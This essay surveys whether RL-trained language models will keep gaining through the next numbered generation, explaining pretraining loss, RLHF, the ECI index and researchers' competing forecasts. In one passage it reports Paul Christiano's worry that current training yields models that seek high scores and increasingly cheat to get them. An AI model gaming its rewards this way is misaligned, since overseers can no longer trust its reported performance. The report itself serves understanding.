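# Whether language models trained with reinforcement learning will keep improving through the next numbered generation

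## What the question asks

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell under numbered names. As of December 2026, the newest are GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4. The three companies build their models in broadly the same way. They first train a network to predict enormous amounts of text, then train it further by trial and error, rewarding outputs that people approve of or that pass automatic tests. Researchers disagree about whether this method will produce another large gain in GPT-7, Claude 6 or Gemini 5.

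Some of that disagreement is only about words. What one person calls the "paradigm", another considers only half of it. A new whole number in a product name can mark a large change or a very small one, and whether a model is "better" depends on how it is measured. This section therefore covers the method first, and then these three loose terms.

### Pretraining and log-perplexity

Developers call the first stage pretraining. They collect a very large body of text and code, split it into tokens (words or fragments of words), and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. At first the predictions are worthless. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it would have given slightly more probability to the tokens that came next. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues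 text and does little else. If given a question, it may well produce three more, because questions on the web often come in lists.

The quantity that this procedure pushes down is log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and suppose a model gives the correct next words these (invented) probabilities:

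| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average of the last column, 2.61, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that power, about 13.6, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 13 or 14 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures. If more training doubled the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04, the log-perplexity would fall to 2.38.

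Developers make real measurements in the same way, using text they keep out of the training data. OpenAI uses code, which is much more predictable than people's tastes in sweets, so its values are much smaller. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, which means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. Despite this small change, GPT-4 could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning as well as hold a fluent conversation, which GPT-3.5 could already do. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which value.

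### Post-training: rewards from people

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the base model on examples of good answers until it answers questions instead of continuing their text. The next step is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

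Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses grades ultimately based on human opinion. OpenAI made the method famous in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. RLHF has three steps.

The model writes two answers to the same prompt (x), and a person picks the better one (y⁺) over the other (y⁻). Developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a consistent score out of ten.

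Next, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give any answer a number r(x, y) that fits those choices. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. It sets the probability that people prefer y⁺ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the average of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

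over all the pairs. If the reward model puts the preferred answer one unit ahead, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Three units ahead, the loss is 0.05. If it has the order wrong by one unit, the loss is 1.31. Only differences matter, so the absolute level of the reward has no meaning. (The same oddity will come back with the capability index below.)

Finally, the developer trains the language model itself, which the RL literature calls the policy and writes π, to earn a high reward without straying too far from the model π₀ with which this step began:

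maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over those answers of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the old one. With β at 0.1, an answer that the new policy writes twenty times as often as the old one loses 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, units of reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model reproduces the raters' judgments imperfectly and was trained only on ordinary answers. Without it, the policy tends to drift towards strange text that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

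### Rewards from checks, and longer thinking

Human preference is a poor guide when people cannot tell a right answer from a plausible one. RL with verifiable rewards therefore replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer matches the known result or whether a program passes its unit tests.

In one common version of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem several times. Suppose it makes eight attempts and two pass. Each pass scores 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes the tokens of the two successful attempts more probable, in proportion to the 0.75 by which they exceed the average, and the tokens of the six failures less probable, in proportion to the 0.25 by which they fall below it. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.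 The method therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and a way to check whether each attempt succeeded.

Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025) that RL in language models had "finally worked". But he thought the case was conclusive only for competitive programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Published training curves have since covered a slightly wider range of tasks. Microsoft AI (2026) showed its model MAI-Thinking-1 improving over thousands of RL steps on competition maths, hard programming problems and SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software repairs.

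RL of this kind also changed how models behave in use. A model rewarded only for its final answer can first write out a long chain of reasoning, trying one approach, dropping it and trying another. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when someone gives it a task, and it grows with each token the model writes. Customers can now adjust this amount. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists six settings for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, from "none" to "max", and reports that GPT-6.2 Sol does not accept "none". A model's score on a test therefore depends on the effort setting.

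The harness is the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and context during a task. In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

The people who run this process describe it differently. Pachocki describes RL and prompting as ways to "elicit the latent capabilities" of a pretrained model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the RL stage "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code. The difference matters because if RL only draws out what pretraining put in, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and a stall in pretraining would eventually stall everything else.

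### What counts as the paradigm

On a narrow reading, "the paradigm" means pretraining followed by reinforcement learning (RL) on human preferences alone, as in the first ChatGPT. On the standard reading, it means next-token pretraining plus RL with any source of reward. A wide reading also includes changes to the network's architecture, or internal design.

The standard reading is the better one to use because it matches what the companies do and can turn out false, since GPT-7 might use the same two stages and disappoint. The wide reading can hardly turn out false. It counts any large network that learns from data as part of the paradigm, so almost any future success supports it, and the question becomes whether AI will improve at all. The difference between the readings already matters somewhat, given what has been reported about the architecture of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. It will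 be hard to apply cleanly because companies seldom publish enough for outsiders to tell how much of a gain came from the architecture and how much from the training.

Under the narrow reading, the answer becomes close to no. The leading developers stopped relying on human preferences alone some time ago, and most of the gains since then have come from models trained in other ways. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Among models without reasoning, the best score has risen by 6 points a year.

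That comparison is only a rough stand-in for the narrow reading. A model can skip the long reasoning and still have had plenty of RL with verifiable rewards, in which case 6 points overstates how well the old recipe does. But developers also moved their effort to reasoning models, which makes the old recipe look worse than it would have if more people had kept working on it. The dates don't line up perfectly either. Epoch AI finds that the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and says only that this "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models.

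Comparisons between models with near-equal pretraining are cleaner. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss, yet they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's in-house version of ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a log-perplexity near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that these scores shouldn't be compared with public ECI scores, because the in-house version includes Anthropic's private tests, but comparisons within the in-house scale hold up well enough. Something other than better text prediction added 10 points in one family and about 15 in the other, which Kaplan attributes to large-scale RL. A definition that left out RL would miss much of this improvement.

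### What counts as the next generation

The next generation is GPT-7, Claude 6 or Gemini 5, whichever comes first. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that any of them has been released. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI. On 1 December, according to TecAdmin, OpenAI recommended only GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2 models as replacements for those it was retiring. The same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of the "next class of models" as still to come, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

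The evidence for Anthropic is indirect. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has put off pretraining its next flagship from November to January, so that model will not appear soon. It is also unclear whether Anthropic will call it Claude 6. There is less evidence for Google, but Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* (2026) still named Gemini 4 as the current line, next to Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

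Whole numbers are a somewhat arbitrary unit, because companies choose them and do so inconsistently. TechRadar reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) that OpenAI will retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December under a policy of dropping models "two generations back", but GPT-5.6 is only one whole number behind GPT-6.2. A new number also doesn't guarantee a new base model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's log-perplexity barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall again with GPT-5.3, in the middle of a numbered generation.

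Point releases also make it harder to judge progress between generations. If GPT-6.1, GPT-6.2 and perhaps a GPT-6.5 each include part of the improvement, GPT-7 will look like a modest advance over its immediate predecessor and an impressive one over the first GPT-6. Both comparisons are valid, so it is easy to pick the one that supports a preferred conclusion. It is fairer to measure the gain against the time it took.

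### What counts as a gain

No single test covers the whole range from GPT-4 to GPT-7. Giving an old model and a new one the same test measures the gain between them only until the test saturates. At that point, the best models score so close to full marks that their scores no longer distinguish them. According to Epoch AI, that takes between one and three years. Older models all score zero on harder tests, so those tests can't be used to compare them.

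Pachocki proposes log-perplexity as a longer-lasting measure, and it has the advantage that models never reach a perfect score. But it is the wrong measure for this question, because it covers only pretraining, and so misses the gap between GPT-4o and o1, and because it is hard to compare between companies. In the chocolate sentence, for example, another company's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) might split the last word into "choc" and "olate". If the model gives "choc" a probability of 0.02 and is then certain of "olate", the total of the negative logs is still 7.82, but the average is now over four tokens, so log-perplexity drops from 2.61 to 1.96 even though the model has not improved. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026), Microsoft's AI chief made the general point that different labs' scores are not directly comparable.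 Scores also depend on the choice of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 546 domains of English and code because a model's fit to one body of text need not carry over to another.

That leaves an index made from many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, supply the method behind ECI. They assume that each model m has a capability C, that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that

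score(m, b) = σ( α × (C − D) )

with the same σ as in the Bradley–Terry formula. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. The slope says how abruptly scores climb around that point. Take an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 4. A model with capability 1.5 scores 12%, one with 2.0 scores 50%, one with 2.5 scores 88% and one with 3.0 scores 98%. The steps in capability are equal, yet the last of them adds only 10 percentage points where the one before added 38. This is saturation, and it is why a shrinking gain on an old benchmark says little about whether progress has slowed.

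Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They used least squares to find the values that best fit all the scores at once. This works because different models share some benchmarks. If one model was tested on A and B, and a later model on B and C, their scores on B connect their results. Item response theory, which psychologists use to grade exam candidates, works on a similar principle. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes it as relating an unobservable trait to observable responses. Epoch AI says its public index uses 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the original paper and some DeepMind staff worked on it, but the index belongs to Epoch.

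The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves each predicted score unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A capability of 150 is therefore not "15% more" than one of 130, and a single value can be interpreted only by comparing it with another.

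Differences in ECI are meaningful. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano at high effort with an ECI of 138.8 and GPT-5 mini at medium effort with 142.0, and the two scored 8% and 19% on the same set of FrontierMath problems (research-level mathematics). In that region of that benchmark, a difference of about three points corresponded to more than double the score. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points also corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the organisation METR, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes at a stated rate of success. If that correspondence still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means nearly three doublings, or tasks about seven times as long each year.

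The index has weaknesses that come from how it is built. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number per model is a simplification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test with images. A model that excels in one area can still get a mediocre ECI. Difficulty estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are the least certain, because few models have scored well on them yet, and the fit probably overestimates their difficulty. Epoch AI refits everything together as results come in, so an older model's score can shift even if the model is unchanged. Epoch AI only scores models that have at least four benchmark results.

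A lead of one or two points at launch may be noise. Epoch AI gives o1 a value of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and the interval for o1-mini is about five points wide.

The recent trend offers a reasonable standard for what counts as a large gain. If GPT-7 arrives a year after GPT-6, a gain of about 14 points would keep up the pace of the reasoning era, while a gain of 6 would be a return to the rate of models without reasoning. The smaller gain would still be progress, but people who expect the method to yield less over time could fairly cite it as evidence.

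## The main positions

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presented the argument as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic thought that developers would run short of good text within a year, and that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more data than they had. The Skeptic also thought that RL brought out abilities a model already had, and that nobody had shown it adding new ones. The Believer replied that models had kept improving while developers increased their computing power (compute) a hundred-million-fold, and saw no reason why progress would stop exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning. Patel leaned towards the Believer. He gave a 70% chance that by 2040 scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual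 work).

Some of the Skeptic's evidence is out of date, such as GPT-4's score of 1.7% on SWE-bench, a test on which later models did far better. RL clearly has a large effect, since OpenAI's o1 scores about 15 points above GPT-4o with the same log-perplexity. But one of the most optimistic people in the field now describes that effect in almost the same words as the Skeptic's claim about RL.

### Large gains will continue

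That optimist is Jakub Pachocki. His argument in OpenAI's essay on perplexity goes roughly like this:

1. Training a large network to predict text creates abilities that nobody designed.
2. New abilities have appeared as log-perplexity fell. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and models below 0.8 have become much stronger at mathematics and cybersecurity.
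3. Prompting, fine-tuning and RL draw these abilities out for particular uses.
4. Log-perplexity is still falling, so more abilities will follow.

Pachocki expects the next important ones when models reach 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could help produce a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. That would be a change, since OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its log-perplexity during 2026 mainly to long-term research and spending on compute, and only partly to automation.

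His best example comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, the new model began answering long-standing questions one after another. thezvi believes the story but is not sure of the explanation, since everything about these models tends to improve at once. That doubt seems right, because a newer base model usually gets newer post-training too, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that changes only the base.

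Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also expect large gains, but Kaplan gives RL much more of the credit. He calls log-perplexity an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but it is a poor guide to the strength of the finished product. In the figures ITHome reports from his article, GPT-4.5 has a better log-perplexity than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a much worse capability score (137 against 149). So Kaplan, unlike Pachocki, could still expect new abilities if pretraining stalled.

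In practice the two stages help each other. The Believer in Patel's debate explained that RL needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally. In the method described earlier, a model makes eight attempts at a problem and learns nothing if all of them fail. If it solves the problem once in a thousand tries, the chance of at least one success in eight is under 1%. That chance rises to 8% at one in a hundred and 57% at one in ten. Better pretraining can therefore make a useless training problem useful, even if the base model still fails at it most of the time.

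Anthropic may already have made some of the next gain. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's charts, describes three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, on Anthropic's own index. This is more direct evidence than extrapolation, but outsiders can't check it, and nobody has said what the model will be called.

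Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei's latest forecast, in an essay of 30 November, was that no AI could yet create its replacement unaided, but one might soon. The blog treats such warnings as marketing and notes that Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, agrees with Amodei and has less commercial interest in the claim. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks here only for himself. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research. This worries him because he thinks current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them.

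Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki concedes in his measure. Log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it doesn't capture the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. Nobody knows how low it can go, because some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle. He adds that progress on log-perplexity will appear to slow near that floor, while each small improvement will bring a larger leap in intelligence. This could be true, but it makes his position hard to test, because a fast fall in log-perplexity would support it and a slow one could be read as a sign that the floor is near. The position would be seriously weakened only if log-perplexity fell into his 0.68 to 0.7 window with little gain in intelligence.

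### Gains will continue, but each will cost far more

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, accepts that RL has worked but has doubts about the cost of further gains. He argued that by late 2025 developers had stopped getting large gains from bigger pretraining runs and had turned to RL. The early RL gains added little to the total cost of training, because developers had been spending so little on RL that they could multiply that spending many times over. Once RL uses about as much compute as pretraining, scaling it further raises the total cost substantially. He also calculates that RL is quite inefficient at turning extra compute into capability.

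The remaining source of gains is test-time compute, which improves answers but costs money on every task, whereas a developer pays for training once. Ord therefore expects extra compute to bring less progress than people had assumed, and advanced AI to take longer to arrive. He concedes that RL can take a system past human level, which imitation alone usually can't do, and in October 2025 he still thought another jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5 was possible.

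Other writers have a similar worry about supply. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the AI boom has relied on resources that already existed in 2022, such as chip factories that could switch from video games to AI, and vast amounts of digital text. Developers can use up such resources only once. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* lists a compute bottleneck around 2028 among the reasons AGI might come later than its author expects. He gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034.

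A slowdown in compute growth could make yearly improvements much smaller. Suppose, unrealistically, that capability depended only on compute and that every doubling of compute added the same number of ECI points. If fivefold annual growth in compute gives the recent 14 points a year, twofold growth would give 14 × log 2 / log 5, or about 6, which is coincidentally the recent rate among models without reasoning. GPT-7 would still beat GPT-6, but a year's improvement would be less than half of what people are used to.

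One reply to Ord is that capability doesn't depend only on compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, as 凤凰网 reports. A year earlier, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the trend of ever larger pretraining runs. If McCandlish is right, Anthropic advanced the frontier with training runs under a tenth of that size. This weakens the assumption that each gain needs a far larger run, but it doesn't refute Ord, because McCandlish's figure covers single training runs and leaves out the experiments behind them, which may be where much of the money goes.

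Ord's claim that pretraining had stalled also now looks doubtful. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI admits that its test text is small. If the faster fall is real, the slowdown that Ord described in 2025 looks more like a pause, which is what the researchers quoted by Transformer thought at the time. They attributed it to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models, and expected large pretraining runs to return.

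### Scores will rise, but another method is needed

Four well-known researchers doubt that this kind of training leads to human-like intelligence, however high the scores go. They all object that a finished model stops learning. A new employee can learn from a mistake by the next day and be good at the job within months. A language model can keep notes, but its internal numbers stay the same until the developer trains it again. These four are often grouped as "the sceptics", but they agree little about the remedy.

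Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta before leaving to start his own company, objects to predicting tokens at all. He has often argued that if each token has a small probability e of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent and permanent, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 5,000. LeCun wants machines that learn from video and other observation to predict in abstract terms what will happen in the world, and then use those predictions to plan.

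The formula is correct, but it doesn't describe current models well. Reasoning models often backtrack from a wrong step, so an error need not be permanent. If errors were permanent, longer chains of thought would make answers worse, but they generally make them better. LeCun's broader point, that text provides little knowledge about the physical world, doesn't depend on the formula.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to imitate what a person would say, rather than learning what will happen when they act. In his view, they have no goal in the world and so no way to find out that they were wrong. He would have a system keep learning from the results of its own actions for as long as it runs. LeCun favors a nearly opposite design, since he has long treated RL as a final step to be used sparingly.

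The best case for Sutton's view comes from board games. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the game of Go, first learned from human play and then improved through RL. Its successor AlphaZero started with random moves instead of human examples and became stronger. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) suggests that language models may be limited in the same way as AlphaGo, because learning from human text first could trap their reasoning in a "local minimum", a state that small adjustments can't improve although a much better one exists elsewhere. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner after every game, so even a random player sometimes wins. A network that produces random text will essentially never write a working program, so all eight of its attempts would fail and it wouldn't improve. Learning from human text first solves that problem, even if it also limits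 the model's reasoning.

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, is more frustrated with RL than opposed to it. In an interview with Patel in October 2025, he said that AGI was still about a decade away and complained about how little models learn from each attempt in RL. A model may work for hundreds of steps and then receive a single number. If the answer is right, training reinforces every step, including the detours and the lucky mistakes. His forecast may be out of date. According to thezvi, in *AI #169*, Karpathy joined Anthropic in 2026 to work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. People take jobs for many reasons, but his choice suggests that he doesn't expect the current method to stop producing gains soon.

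Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the models' main defect is poor generalisation. In a November 2025 interview, he compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at competitions, but is no better than a less drilled classmate at the rest of the job. RL on tasks that resemble the benchmarks may produce models like this. Sutskever concedes more than LeCun or Sutton does. He expects the current approach to keep improving for some time and to earn a great deal of money, but he thinks the next fundamental advance will require new research ideas.

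On this view, GPT-7 will score higher than GPT-6 but still fail in ways a competent person wouldn't, especially in work that lasts for months or can't be checked against known answers. The published evidence is of little use in testing this prediction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress since 2024 but warns that the speedup may not extend to tasks where correctness is hard to verify, which are poor targets for RL.

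The weakness of the position is that nobody can specify the missing ingredient very well. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (August 2025) suggests memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, but its author admits that all of these are debatable (ChatGPT already had a kind of memory) and that he doesn't really know what is missing. Almost no new model could disprove a claim this vague. The position would be more convincing if its supporters named in advance a task that GPT-7 will fail.

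### The credit belongs to what surrounds the model

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of large language models, agrees with much of the previous complaint but has his own explanation for why the products keep getting better. He argues that neural networks are good at recognising patterns but unreliable at following exact rules, while ordinary software is the reverse. Developers have quietly been combining the two by letting models run code, search the web and submit their work to checking programs. Marcus calls such combinations neurosymbolic and has recommended them for decades. In the summer of 2025 he argued that o3 and Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had improved largely because of such tools, and that this supported his view over that of people who had relied on scale.

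On Marcus's view, GPT-7 will improve most on tasks that software can do or check, but it will still make basic errors without its tools. He can accept any benchmark gain because he disputes only its cause.

He is at least partly right about the products. Second Thoughts credits current progress to general-purpose models and to agent harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code. These harnesses split a large project into pieces a model can handle, so a model that can answer questions on its own can also write substantial software.

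He can't explain everything this way. At launch, o1 could not search the web or run code, yet it far outscored GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is even harder for him to explain, because OpenAI measures it on the base model, before adding any harness.

Marcus could correctly answer that RL with verifiable rewards relies on unit tests and answer checkers, which are symbolic software. But if a checker used only in training makes a model neurosymbolic, then almost every leading model has been neurosymbolic since 2024, and the same progress could be described as either the failure or the success of scaling. The narrower claim worth testing is that a new model loses most of its advantage over the old one when its tools are taken away.

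### What they agree on

None of these ten people appears to predict that the next generation will bring no benchmark gains. The closest to such a prediction were Patel's invented Skeptic, who thought in 2023 that scores were levelling off, and headlines in late 2024 saying that scaling was dead. The real sceptics are more careful. Sutskever expects improvement, Ord expects slower improvement, and LeCun, Sutton and Marcus mainly deny that better test scores would show what enthusiasts think they show.

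A higher score for GPT-7 will therefore do little on its own to resolve the disagreement. A gain of about 14 ECI points after a year would be evidence against Ord's position, and a gain of about 6 would be evidence against Pachocki and Kaplan's. Both results would be consistent with the other sceptics' views.

Most of the participants also have something to gain. Pachocki, Kaplan, Amodei and now Karpathy work for companies that sell language models, while LeCun and Sutskever run companies founded on the idea that something better is possible. Because both sides have such interests, there is reason to trust their data more than their forecasts, but little reason to favor one side.

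### Where they part

Their disagreements come down to six questions.

1. What happened at GPT-5 and GPT-6? Critics took the muted reception of GPT-5 as a sign that scaling had run out. But according to Epoch AI's estimate, which Transformer reports, OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so it was a poor test of whether larger pretraining runs still pay.
2. Is pretraining still improving? Pachocki's forecast depends on a yes. Ord's depended on a no, and he now questions the measurements.
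3. How far can reinforcement learning go? Kaplan sees large gains that log-perplexity misses. Ord thinks the cheap ones are nearly over, and Karpathy and Sutton each think the method learns from the wrong kind of feedback.
4. Will there be enough compute, data, money and research? Pachocki and Christiano expect AI to supply more and more of the research itself. If it does, a shortage of chips may matter less than Ord's argument implies. If new ideas need large experiments to test them, it may matter just as much.
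5. Will developers hold the next generation back? Oddly, those who expect the largest gains are also the ones asking for limits. Pachocki and Amodei both want developers to pace their work, and Christiano would probably slow down now. A large gain could exist inside a company for months before customers see it.
6. Do higher scores mean greater capability? Pachocki points to new mathematics as evidence that they do. LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever doubt that test results carry over to ordinary work, and Marcus wants to know how much of the score belongs to the model.

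## What happened at GPT-5 and GPT-6

People asked before both GPT-5 and GPT-6 whether the next model would disappoint. Both models now exist, so there are two past cases to examine.

### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was far better than the model behind the original ChatGPT. Many people expected a larger GPT-5 to follow soon and bring a similar improvement. By late 2024 OpenAI had released GPT-4o and o1 but nothing called GPT-5, and in one week that November several news organisations reported signs that progress was slowing. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* collects their findings. The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on earlier models by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a forthcoming Gemini was falling short of Google's own expectations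 and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was running late. Sutskever told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling, and that the field was now back in an age of "wonder and discovery".

OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, according to Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors*. Early users also found it worse at mathematics, coding and logic than OpenAI's existing reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini. Marcus called it "a nothing burger". Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" from the company's perspective.

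Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI originally meant Orion to be GPT-5. The model never showed a large improvement across the board, so the company apparently gave it a smaller number.

It is less clear that Orion was a failure of scaling. Scaling laws are the regularities researchers have found between a model's performance and its compute, data and network size. Each tenfold increase in compute produces a roughly similar improvement. According to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, OpenAI increased pretraining compute about a hundredfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but only about tenfold between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Based on compute alone, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 should have been about half as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is consistent with raising the version number by half.

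*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tests whether scaling still worked for GPT-4.5, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of each other. The models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Meta had little time to improve its methods between them, so the differences in their scores mostly reflect compute. Extending the relationship between compute and scores to a tenfold increase in compute gives a prediction for how far GPT-4.5 should beat GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 matched or slightly exceeded it. This is decent evidence that scaling still worked, but the result is less impressive for OpenAI than it looks, because the company also had two years to find better methods, which should have lifted GPT-4.5 above a forecast based on compute alone.

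Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 137.6 on its index, 11 points above GPT-4 and higher than any earlier model without reasoning. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached 142.7 two months before.

### GPT-5

Altman promised in February 2025 that GPT-5 would follow in "weeks/months". It arrived nearly six months later, on 7 August, and wasn't the giant model people had been waiting for since 2023. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that every earlier GPT had used more training compute than its predecessor. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* describes GPT-5 as more of a product release. It consisted of a general model, a "thinking" version for harder problems and a router that chooses between them for each prompt.

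*GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* calls the GPT-5 launch botched, but argues that the models themselves were very good and that people used OpenAI's models more afterwards. The essay also complains that people in Washington were quickly deciding that GPT-5 had failed and that AI wouldn't get much better.

Epoch AI's scores help explain both reactions. GPT-5 scored 150.0, and the best model from any other company, xAI's Grok 4, scored 146.9. But OpenAI's o3-pro had reached 147.5 in June, so a customer already paying for it gained only 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Someone who had only used GPT-4o, which scored about 129, gained around 20 points, at least when the router picked the thinking version.

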